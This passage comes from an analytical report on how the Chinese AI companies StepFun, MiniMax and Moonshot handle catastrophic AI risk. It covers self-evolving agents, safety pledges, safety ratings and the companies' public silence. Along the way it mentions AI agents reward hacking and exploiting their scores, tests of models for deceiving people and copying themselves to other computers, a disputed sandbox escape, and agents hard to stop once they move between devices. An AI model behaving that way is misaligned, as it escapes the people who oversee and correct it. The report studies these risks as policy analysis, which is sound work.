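Jiang made his three predictions on 12 September 2025 at the Bund Summit, a conference in Shanghai. GMT8 Press' *Intelligent entities will present three major development trends in the future* (2025) describes the last as a move "from experiential learning to self-evolution". Jiang argued that human data is limited and biased, and that AI can't surpass human intelligence by relying on it alone. He said that in future, agents would learn by interacting with their environment.

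The English wording is puzzling, because an agent that learns from its environment is learning from experience. Jiang probably meant that agents would rely less on recorded human experience and more on their own.

His argument works well for some tasks. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner. For most work, developers have to invent a way of scoring the agent, and the agent may learn to exploit the score, as MiniMax's Olive Song has described. Human data may also take AI further than Jiang suggested, since a model that has learned what thousands of specialists know could solve problems that none of them could alone.

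Agents are harder to supervise when they work for longer. If a supervisor has time to check 50 randomly chosen actions a day, she has a 10% chance of seeing any particular harmful one when the agent takes 500 actions a day, but only a 1% chance when it takes 5,000. An agent acting in the physical world can also do damage that restoring a backup won't repair. An agent that evolves by itself may behave differently from the version that passed its safety tests, and one that surpasses human intelligence may do work that people can't judge.

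David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had made a similar forecast a few months earlier in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They did draw conclusions about safety, warning that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that AI might become harder to interpret as it moved away from human data. They also pointed out that experiments in the physical world take time, which naturally limits how fast AI can improve. For example, an AI can't learn whether a new drug works before patients respond to it.

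The summary by GMT8 Press contains no such conclusion from Jiang. It is only three sentences long, so he may have said something about safety that the summary left out.

### The predictions in StepFun's own models

StepFun's technical report on an agent model it released in February 2026, the StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), gives "self-evolution" a concrete and fairly modest meaning. It describes a loop for training agents that write code:

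1. An agent takes a software project from the website GitHub and tries to build an environment in which the project runs. It succeeds about 40% of the time.
2. Agents attempt programming tasks in the environments that work, and automatic tests check the results.
3. StepFun trains the model on what happened in both kinds of work. Practice at building environments makes it better at coding, and coding makes it better at building environments.
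4. The improved model can build more environments for further training.

StepFun collected 50,000 working environments this way, from more than 15,000 projects. The team called the process a "positive feedback loop for model self-evolution". The model helped produce its own training material, but StepFun's engineers designed the loop and the rewards.

Step 5 Preview, StepFun's latest flagship model, took over more of the engineers' work. In its launch post of 20 September 2026, StepFun described giving the model 24 hours to speed up a chip kernel. Step 5 Preview wrote changes, measured the speed, and went back to its best version whenever a change made things worse. After about 22 hours it had a kernel 3% faster than the one Claude Opus 5 produced.

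StepFun then gave Step 5 Preview another 24 hours to improve a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, at mathematics. Step 5 Preview decided how to adjust the training data, looked at the results and tried again. The smaller model's score on AIME24, a set of American competition problems, rose from 53.3% to 60%, the same result Opus 5 achieved.

AIME24 has only 30 problems. If StepFun scored one attempt at each, the smaller model went from 16 correct answers to 18, which could easily be luck. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Step 5 Preview is good at training other models. It is better evidence of what StepFun wants agents to do, because the company let Step 5 Preview make many of the decisions involved in training another model. Moonshot and MiniMax advertise similar abilities.

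Step 5 Preview also spent more than three hours turning a circuit board into a keyboard with voice input. It read the device's documentation, wrote the code, and used a camera and a direct connection to the board to see what was going wrong. So a year after Jiang's speech, StepFun was advertising early examples of all three trends he had predicted.

### What StepFun publishes about safety

The table of contents of *Step 3.5 Flash* lists no section on safety. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 at least included scores for harmful requests. StepFun sorted the 870,687 examples in its first round of fine-tuning into nine categories, including mathematics, code, logic and tool use, and none of them is safety. The "general" category may contain some examples of refusing dangerous requests, but StepFun doesn't give a figure for them.

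StepFun did train the model to be more honest. Answers with invented citations or overconfident claims earned no reward. The team also worked to stop the model from falsely claiming to have looked something up online. StepFun treats honesty as a matter of quality, as Moonshot did with K2.

StepFun trained the model on about 30,000 expert-level chemistry examples to strengthen its reasoning by exposing it to unfamiliar patterns of thought. The examples may all be harmless, but their effect on the model deserves a safety test. A developer with a frontier safety framework would want to know whether the extra training also made the model more useful to someone trying to produce a chemical weapon.

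StepFun's model cards are mostly for developers. The card for Step-3, which StepFun released openly in July 2025, gives the model's dimensions, benchmark results and instructions for running it. *Step 3.7 Flash*, the card for StepFun's May 2026 model, explains where to get the model and which computers can run it, including a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much too large for such a machine, so far more people can run Step 3.7 Flash privately. That makes testing before release more important, even if the model is less capable.

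The chip maker NVIDIA, which also offers Step 3.7 Flash, lists the data used to test and evaluate the model as "Undisclosed". This is weak evidence about whether StepFun tested the model's safety, because the same page also lists its benchmark score as "Undisclosed", and developers usually like to advertise their scores. NVIDIA advises anyone who builds the model into a product to test it further, but the weights are already public by then.

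StepFun published the weights of Step 5 Preview on 15 October, 25 days after launching the model. Outsiders had about twice as long to test it before the weights were released as they had with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But StepFun had announced the release date at launch, before any outsider could have reported a problem. According to 每日经济新闻's *阶跃Step 5 Preview权重开放* (2026), StepFun released the weights with a technical blog post and developer tools. The article does not mention a system card.

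### Yin Qi on agents that act for people

At the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Yin predicted that computers, phones, cars and robots would become different "bodies" for the same agent, which could move freely between them. *直击WAIC* (郑, 2026) reports that he also said agents would have their own identities and credit records, find partners and complete transactions by themselves.

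He then said the industry has to work out whom an agent acts for and who is responsible for the consequences. It also has to make sure that people can trust agents' identities, control their permissions and trace their actions. He called for new technology, new forms of governance and a new social contract.

These are good questions, and Yin's own predictions make them more urgent. Switching off a phone won't stop an agent that can move to a car, and stopping an agent may leave the other agents it has hired running. Researchers who study loss of control worry about AI that copies itself to computers its operators can't reach. Yin was describing movement that the owner permits, but the same technical ability would make an agent that ignored its owner harder to contain.

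Still, Yin didn't name a catastrophe or suggest that people might be unable to correct an agent. Most of what he described could apply to ordinary mistakes, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. His remarks therefore don't reach step 3 on the scale, loss of control, though they come closer to it than anything else in StepFun's record.

StepFun can now answer some of these questions itself. When it supplies a model to a phone maker, the two companies decide together which apps the model can use, according to 镜相工作室's *阶跃星辰：一家AI公司找答案的三年* (2026). In October StepFun began selling its own phone, the STEPX Neo, for 3,999 yuan. The phone's built-in agent, Amoo, works with services including Alipay and the ride-hailing company Didi. StepFun lists *anquan* as one of Amoo's three core features, along with memory and the ability to decide and act. The word probably refers mainly to protecting payments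 and personal data here, since the phone can spend its owner's money.

StepFun could publish what Amoo may do without asking and how often it stops mid-task when its owner tells it to. This would show what Yin means by controllable permissions.

### A thin record

Searches in English and Chinese found no StepFun statement that mentions mass death or loss of control, no threshold commitment, and no remark about catastrophic risk from a senior StepFun researcher. The searches covered Jiang's and Yin's speeches and interviews, the Step launch posts, model cards and technical reports, and press coverage of the company's planned listing. StepFun's researchers and engineers may well discuss the subject privately.

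No StepFun prospectus has surfaced either, and one may not appear soon. StepFun suspended its Hong Kong listing shortly after the authorities announced on 24 November that they were investigating Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, according to a Reuters report relayed by Lianhe Zaobao in *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026). Securities regulators are reviewing technology investments connected with Chen, and StepFun has received money from a Shanghai state investment company. A StepFun prospectus would reveal more about safety than most AI companies' would, because a phone maker has to consider what it would owe customers if their agent emptied their accounts.

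StepFun's low profile abroad might explain part of the silence. Foreign journalists and researchers are less likely to question a company they have barely heard of, and Jiang has had fewer chances than Yang to be asked about Hinton's warnings. But foreign developers have almost certainly noticed its models. 智东西's *OpenRouter周榜全球第二，这个国产模型终于开源了* (2026) reported that in mid-October Step 5 Preview was the second most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 18.8 trillion tokens in a week.

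A low profile abroad also can't explain why so little has surfaced in Chinese. Jiang and Yin both spoke about the future of agents to large audiences in Shanghai, and could have raised the danger there without being asked. A company also doesn't need to be famous to include a page of safety results in a technical report.

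## Public pledges and safety ratings compared

MiniMax is the only one of the three companies known to have signed public pledges on AI safety. One of the two it signed required it to publish a frontier safety framework, which it doesn't appear to have done. Moonshot signed neither, yet it has published more than MiniMax about the dangers of its models. The best-known rating of AI companies' safety covers none of the three.

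### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 initial signatories, of which the only Chinese one was Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai. The following January, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argued that more Chinese signatures could help lay the groundwork for a global industry consensus. MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), but Moonshot and StepFun did not.

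A signatory promises to:

1. assess the severe risks of its most advanced models before deploying them;
2. set thresholds at which such a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
3. say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all;
4. publish a safety framework showing how it has done this, by the next summit, in Paris.

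The pledge never mentions loss of control. Each company decides which severe risks to set thresholds for, so it could choose cyberattacks and leave out AI that resists correction. A company that signs is only promising to make a threshold commitment (step 4 of the four-step scale), because there is no test or level of danger until it publishes its framework.

MiniMax joined three days before the Paris summit, so missing that deadline means little. But ten months later *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, still included MiniMax among the signatories without a framework, and none has appeared since.

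Of the 20 signatories on METR's list, 12 had published a framework. The other eight were the three Chinese signatories, France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and IBM and Samsung, which had published only documents with a narrower purpose. Three signatories picked at random would all be among those eight about one time in 20. That suggests Chinese companies are less likely to publish a framework, but three companies are too few to be sure.

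### The Chinese pledges

In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance, which is run from a state research institute, issued its own safety commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) lists 17 first signatories, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which appears under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology. Moonshot and StepFun are not on the list, though either could have joined later. Megvii, which StepFun's chairman Yin Qi co-founded, did sign, but its signature doesn't bind StepFun and came a year before Yin became chairman.

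Signatories promise to put someone in charge of AI safety, define "risk baselines", test models before release, and protect their data and infrastructure. They also promise to take "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases and to inform the public clearly about a model's limits and potential risks. The last commitment, on frontier research, includes studying "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. That phrase may only mean unpredictable behaviour, but it is closer to loss of control than anything in the Seoul text.

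AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones, and the two do overlap on testing and internal risk management. But the Chinese text doesn't require a company to publish a framework or to do anything when a model crosses a risk baseline. A company could release a model it had found to be dangerous without breaking the pledge, as long as it disclosed the risk. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, calls the pledge an example of "imagined convergence" with Western worries about AI. The lack of consequences for crossing a baseline supports that view, but the pledge also mentions uncontrollable agents, so it covers more than content safety.

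A revised version came out in July 2025, at the Shanghai conference where Yan Junjie gave his keynote. The bilingual text republished by Secrss, a Chinese security news site, adds a commitment on international cooperation and a promise to guard against misuse in high-risk settings, and drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements. On the four-step scale, the text became clearer about misuse (step 2) and moved away from loss of control (step 3). The announcement didn't say which companies had signed this version.

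According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the alliance has also drawn up commitments on agent safety, and 13 Chinese companies have signed them. It is unclear whether Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun is among them.

MiniMax seems to have kept part of the 2024 pledge, since Olive Song described the safety tests before launch that the commitment on testing requires. Judging by its publicity for M3.1 Flash, the company does not seem to have kept its promise to inform the public.

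### Counting published tests

Most Chinese developers publish very little about the safety of their models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including all three start-ups, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those 31 had such a result by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though it noted that the companies could have tested them privately.

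The percentage makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Nine companies released an average of 95 models each, and many of those must be small or specialised versions that nobody would expect to have a full safety report. Counting only flagship models would be fairer. The count also omits Moonshot's hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company published five weeks after the count ended. The timing of the results is harder to excuse, because 22 of the 31 came after launch.

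### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, covers nine companies, but not Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun.

Their absence is not evidence of how safe they are, because the institute looks for companies with the most capable models. For this edition it used a public leaderboard from 11 April, three months before Kimi K3 came out. It also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten.

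The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey sent to each company. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. Each expert graded the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Domain | Anthropic | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
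|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D- |
| Overall | C+ | D- | F |

Existential safety, the domain most relevant to loss of control, covers a company's plans for keeping AI under control once it matches or exceeds people. No company scored above D+ in this domain. Alibaba, the other Chinese company in the index, also got D- overall. The American company xAI and Mistral both failed.

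One indicator under information sharing measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk. Yang Zhilin's remark in January 2026 that AGI could threaten humanity would have earned Moonshot some credit on that indicator, and K2's safety tests would have helped the company a little under risk assessment. The reviewers criticised Zhipu for leaving existential safety entirely to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". Based on the public record, they could have made much the same criticism of StepFun.

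### Tests by Chinese assessors

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, tests the models themselves. Its risk monitor covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each risk, it calculates an index that rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with the strength of its safeguards.

An early report from the project, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, found that the highest index any model had reached rose within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the worst model so far, so they can't fall even if most models improve. The indices for GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout, while MiniMax's rose early and then declined, as did DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. Since new models are seldom worse at hacking than old ones, the decline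 probably means that MiniMax strengthened its safeguards, even though it had not published a framework.

Concordia AI's later findings are less encouraging. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the monitor in July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

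The newsletter also covers what Chinese developers do. Between August and October, its summaries mentioned Moonshot's curb on hacking, the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's work against reward hacking in agents, and a new safety department at ByteDance. They didn't mention MiniMax or StepFun.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has tested models from two of the three start-ups. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* covers tests of MiniMax-M2.1 and a version of Kimi K2 for abilities such as deceiving people and copying themselves to other computers. Both models are now several generations old. No comparable test of a StepFun model has surfaced, so StepFun, which has said the least publicly about catastrophic risk, is also the least examined of the three.

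### The companies side by side

The last column below shows how far each company has gone on the four-step scale, either in its own words or in a text it signed.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance's pledge, 2024 | Frontier safety framework | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Furthest point on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Not signed | Not among the first signatories | None found | Not assessed | Step 2 (misuse) with part of step 4, in the K3.1 Pro release policy; Yang's remarks are nearest to step 3 |
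| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | Signed | None found | Not assessed | Just short of step 3 (loss of control), in Song's interview and the alliance's pledge |
| StepFun | Not signed | Not among the first signatories | None found | Not assessed | None; Yin's questions about who controls agents come closest |
| Zhipu | Signed May 2024 | Signed | None | D- | Just short of step 3, in the alliance's pledge |
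| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | None | F | Just short of step 3, in the alliance's pledge |
| Anthropic | Signed May 2024 | Open to Chinese companies | First published September 2023 | C+ | Step 4 (threshold commitment), on weapons and automated AI research; weakened in 2026 |

The entries for Zhipu and DeepSeek are based only on the pledge, so they may understate what those companies' leaders, such as DeepSeek's founder, have said.

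Among the three start-ups, signing a pledge is a poor predictor of what a company discloses. Moonshot made no pledge but published test results for K2 and K3.1 Pro. MiniMax made two pledges, but its frankest remarks came from an interview with a researcher.

### Publication, practice and American norms

A Chinese developer could fairly object that ratings like the AI Safety Index reward companies for writing documents, and the index's own grades give this some support. Anthropic scores about one letter grade above Zhipu on current harms, where much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, but two to three above it on safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, where the evidence is mostly documents. Zhipu's models may therefore be closer to Anthropic's in practice than the overall grades suggest, at least on ordinary harms, though the current-harms benchmarks reveal little about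 loss of control.

Publishing a framework also doesn't make a company careful. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet on the Seoul commitments (2025) described Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but based this on Anthropic's own survey answer.

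The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it can't verify their claims, and that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It tries to address these problems with its survey, which lets companies describe unpublished work. Zhipu filled it in, but DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't.

A better defence of grading companies on what they publish is that outsiders can hold a company only to promises they can read. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023. Because the old versions are public, the institute's reviewers could see that in 2026 Anthropic retreated from its commitment to pause, and they criticised it for that. If MiniMax had a private threshold for withholding a model and relaxed it, nobody outside the company would know.

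As for American norms, the institute gives its graders a summary of Chinese law for each domain, and one of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), credited Chinese rules with giving companies there a stronger baseline of accountability on some indicators. The 2026 edition attributes Zhipu's grade largely to those rules rather than to the company's own initiative. That credit may even be too generous on catastrophic risk, because the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese regulators still concentrate on content.

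The objection is strongest for Moonshot and StepFun, which never agreed to publish a framework. It is much weaker for MiniMax, which chose to join the Seoul commitments nine months after the summit, when it could see exactly what they required. Loss of control is also not a purely American test, since assessors in Beijing and Shanghai already test Chinese models for it.

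## Explanations from belief, competition and money

The three companies may say so little about catastrophic risk because their founders have never come across the arguments about it, don't expect superintelligence, or think the danger is the leading company's problem. The companies may also have nothing to gain from warning anyone. Each explanation leads to predictions, and some of those predictions don't match the record.

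### Whether the founders know the arguments

The Chinese press carries a great deal about the arguments for catastrophic AI risk, which suggests that the founders have come across them. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Subject | Chinese articles found | Likely readership |
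|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | How the United States could stay ahead | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | How states could deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | The risks of powerful AI, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

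Much of the best coverage came from WeChat technology accounts that have millions of followers and that people at Chinese AI companies probably read. But 85% of the sources presented the essays' arguments without taking a position on them.

The general press has also covered the subject. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates a Global Times report, carried by a Chinese news account on 10 September 2026, that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

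There is also direct evidence that two of the founders know about the debate over AI risk. A journalist asked Moonshot's Yang Zhilin about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in February 2024, and he answered without needing an explanation. MiniMax's Yan Junjie spoke at the same conference as Hinton in 2025. No comparable evidence has surfaced about StepFun's Jiang Daxin, but he is unlikely to have missed the debate, because he was a senior executive at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, until about the time he founded StepFun.

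A weaker version of this explanation is that the founders know the conclusion but not the reasoning. Someone can learn from a news summary that AI may escape human control without learning why a model that seems honest might have hidden aims. Yang's 2024 dismissal of interpretability fits this version, because he overlooked that possibility. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) lists several recent projects to spread safety and rationalist writing in China, so some people evidently think the reasoning still has to reach readers there.

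Even the weaker version of the unawareness explanation doesn't fit MiniMax's researchers. Olive Song's team had to deal with reward hacking in training, so they knew about the problem whether or not they had read Western writing on it. Unawareness may explain some shallow early answers, but it can't explain the companies' reticence in 2026.

### AGI without superintelligence

In November 2026 Jacques Thibodeau, who writes as jacquesthibs, said his impression was that Chinese AI companies were "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", and he suspected that this shaped how they think about risk. If he is right, a founder could sincerely believe in AGI and still find an AI takeover far-fetched. An AI about as capable as a person might cause trouble, but companies can usually deal with a troublesome employee. People have much less reason to expect that they could deal with a superintelligence far cleverer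 than all of them.

This explanation predicts that founders will talk freely about AGI but rarely about anything beyond it, and that is mostly what they do. Chinese laboratory leaders who do use the word "superintelligence" may mean something weaker by it than safety researchers do. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said that computers' strengths in calculation, programming and search might together produce superintelligence, "perhaps exceeding human capabilities in certain areas", in ChinaTalk's translation. Exceeding humans in certain areas is a low standard, which chess computers had met by the late 1990s.

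But outright disbelief in AI beyond human level is inconsistent with what Yang and Jiang have said. In 2024, Yang predicted such AI, and Jiang's argument for self-evolving agents makes sense only if he expects it too.

Other Chinese companies now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. According to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist calls it "a very plain idea". Zhipu has made it part of its plans for investors' money. In a stock exchange notice of 12 September, the company said it would raise about HK$39.3 billion and put about 60% of it into its next model, a system it calls "fully self-training", and the computing power for both. 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* explains the three parts of this system:

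1. Models generate training data and check it, partly by competing with and reviewing one another, while people inspect samples.
2. Agents turn real work into practice tasks, try them, and write the programs that judge whether an attempt succeeded.
3. Models improve the software that trains and runs them.

The next model then trains in environments that the previous one built. Five days after the notice, Tang reported an early example of the third part. In two weeks, an agent had helped triple the speed of the system that runs one of Zhipu's models. Tang said Zhipu was still far from full recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. He also said that people still set the goals and review every high-risk change, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

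This weakens Thibodeau's explanation but doesn't refute it. Takeover arguments depend on self-improvement continuing well past human level. Someone who thinks of self-improvement as a way to reach AGI, or just to run a model faster, may never ask what happens afterwards.

Many Chinese researchers also expect the process to be slow. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who previously worked at OpenAI, said at AGI-Next that AI was already learning by itself in limited ways, which he saw as gradual change rather than a sudden leap. Qian finds in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Chinese scientists often expect AGI to need experience of the physical world, gained through robots. Jiang's roadmap, which includes a world model and agents in physical devices, is an example.

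Suppose the first generation of models takes six months to develop, and each later generation takes 20% less time than the one before on the work AI can speed up. If AI can speed up all of the work, ten generations take about 27 months and the eleventh takes about 20 days. If half of the original six months goes on physical experiments that AI can't speed up, ten generations take about 43 months and the eleventh still takes more than three months. People would then have time to test each model before the next one arrived, but they would have to use that time, and even a slow process can end with a system they can't correct.

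All three start-ups already promote models that help to build or improve other models. Qian reported that in February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code, but didn't call this recursive self-improvement. By December the company was using the term to promote itself.

A takeover could also seem remote to anyone confident that people can always switch an AI off. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be simply to pull the plug, cut off the internet and detain those responsible. That might work for a model in a Chinese data centre, but it wouldn't stop copies of Kimi K3 running on private servers in dozens of countries.

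*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and arguing that it could create new risks for human oversight. His case counts against the idea that believing in self-improvement is enough to make a founder speak up about the danger, and also against the idea that founders who believe in it always keep quiet. MiniMax and StepFun promote the same kind of ability without the warning. They may expect the improvement to stop sooner than Tang does, but they have not published anything saying so.

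### Followers and the leader's problem

A company that thinks it is behind may believe that others will meet the worst dangers first. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that these laboratories think American companies are doing the hard work on alignment and security, and that they can "piggyback on that work".

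They had good reasons to see themselves as followers at the start of 2026. At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. He said American companies put much of theirs into next-generation research, while his team used most of its own just to meet existing demands. He put the chance that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20%, and called even that very optimistic. Yao thought the chance was quite high, but only if China could solve problems such as its lack of advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Tang warned that the gap might be widening, and that people comparing open models could easily miss this because the best American models were closed.

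Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, heard similar worries when he visited Moonshot, Zhipu and other labs that April. Most of them trained on Nvidia chips and found Huawei's adequate only for running finished models. He estimated the gap on standard benchmarks at six to nine months, according to 虎嗅网's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026).

A shortage of computing power is a plausible reason for publishing few safety tests, since thousands of trial runs use capacity that could go to training or to paying customers. But it poorly explains saying nothing, because a founder needs no computing power to warn people about loss of control.

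Yan's estimate of the technical gap makes it harder for him to treat the danger as someone else's problem. He put the gap at about 5%, with a fiftieth of the spending. The spending figure fits Lin's range for computing power, but the 5% is unclear without a scale. If Yan meant that the models were nearly as good, he should also have expected them to pose almost the same danger.

A company that is behind can borrow some of the leader's safety work. A Chinese company can copy published methods for finding deception or training a model to refuse, and it can watch what goes wrong with American models before its own reach the same level. But it still has to apply those methods and test the result. The British and American tests of K3 showed that Anthropic's work on Claude doesn't by itself make Kimi any safer.

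K3 and K3.1 Pro both ranked close to the best American models, which also weakened the claim that Moonshot was far behind. If Moonshot said little about catastrophic risk because it was behind, it should have begun to say more as it caught up.

To some extent it did, with the filter and the release policy for K3.1 Pro. Of the three companies, Moonshot has the strongest models and has published the most about their dangers. With only three companies, the same one would rank first on both by chance a third of the time. Other pressures may also explain the change, since the two governments' tests and the disputed sandbox escape came between the two launches.

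The policy itself is better evidence of how a follower thinks, because it judges how much danger is acceptable by the leaders' models. Moonshot no longer has to be far behind to use this reasoning, but the reasoning would stop applying if a Kimi model overtook every closed model.

Lambert expected the gap to widen again, perhaps to a year. That would make the follower explanation more plausible, but it wouldn't make the reasoning behind it any sounder, because a company six months behind still reaches the same dangerous ability six months later.

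### Investors, listings and free models

Chinese AI companies have less money to spare than American ones, and some of their funding comes with political conditions. *Another glimpse of the Chinese AI scene* quotes an article by Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk, who describes an industry where state funds play a major role, most companies are short of cash, and the government may intervene at any time. A founder in that position might well avoid anything that could frighten investors.

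Investors ask about other things. On 31 August Zhipu reported a half-year loss of 2.07 billion yuan on revenue of 954 million. In the question that 每日经济新闻 reported, analysts asked why the company had been so restrained about making its models larger. Less than two weeks later Zhipu told the stock exchange about its self-training plan. Including money it was about to receive, it had by then raised about HK$75.5 billion from investors since January.

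Talk of slowing down may lower AI companies' share prices, though the evidence is slight. On 14 September, a headline from the financial news outlet Yicai linked a sharp fall in the shares of Hong Kong's two listed model companies to new financing and to signals from foreign AI giants that they might slow down. The two causes are hard to separate because Zhipu had just offered new shares at HK$714, about 10% below the market price, which would normally pull the price down regardless of any talk about safety.

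Dependence on investors alone doesn't explain why a company stays quiet about catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI also need enormous sums from investors, yet both speak about it publicly. OpenAI publishes a frontier safety framework. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports that in September Anthropic's Amodei again called for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international safeguards against AI going rogue. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that other American AI leaders made similar calls that month.

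DeepSeek had no need to please outside investors in its first years, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. If investors were what kept Chinese companies quiet, DeepSeek should have been unusually outspoken, but it published no safety framework and failed the AI Safety Index. In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors at a closed meeting, whose leaked transcript Thompson mentions. By the autumn he was known for safety warnings, so he seems to have grown more outspoken as outside investment came closer.

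People at DeepSeek were clearly thinking about very advanced AI. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher there, published a personal blog post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates part of it. Liu specialises in chip software and expected AI to match that work within a year, but kept working on AI, reasoning that other companies would build the same models anyway. In the translated passages, the great danger is that a few companies will control the best AI. Yan chose to raise the same danger in his 2025 keynote.

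| Company | Main source of money | Best models | Leaders on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | Closed | Repeated warnings and calls to slow down |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | Closed | A framework that covers AI self-improvement |
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund, then talks with investors | Open | Little for years, then warnings from Liang |
| Zhipu | Stock market | Open | Tang's warning about human oversight |
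| Moonshot | Outside investors | Open | Yang's two admissions and a policy on hacking |
| MiniMax | Stock market | Open | Nothing from Yan |
| StepFun | Outside investors | Open | Nothing from Jiang; Yin Qi's questions about control |

The third column matches the fourth better than the second does. Lambert saw open releases as a practical way for Chinese companies to win attention and customers while they catch up. Releasing models openly makes it harder for a company to warn that they are dangerous. Anthropic can say that its model is dangerous and then sell access with safeguards, so the warning may even help it win cautious business customers. If MiniMax said the same about M4, people would ask why it was planning to let anyone download it.

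Every open developer in the table is Chinese and every closed one is American, so the pattern may have more to do with politics than with open weights. Mistral, a French company known for its open models, is some evidence that open weights matter, because it signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework and failed the AI Safety Index. But xAI, an American company that keeps its best models closed, also failed the index.

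Moonshot's example shows that an open developer can warn people and still attract money. After reportedly filing for a listing, Moonshot announced that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and investors later valued the company at about $50 billion. However, this warning also advertised how good the model was. A statement that Moonshot might lose control of a future Kimi would be harder to turn into a selling point.

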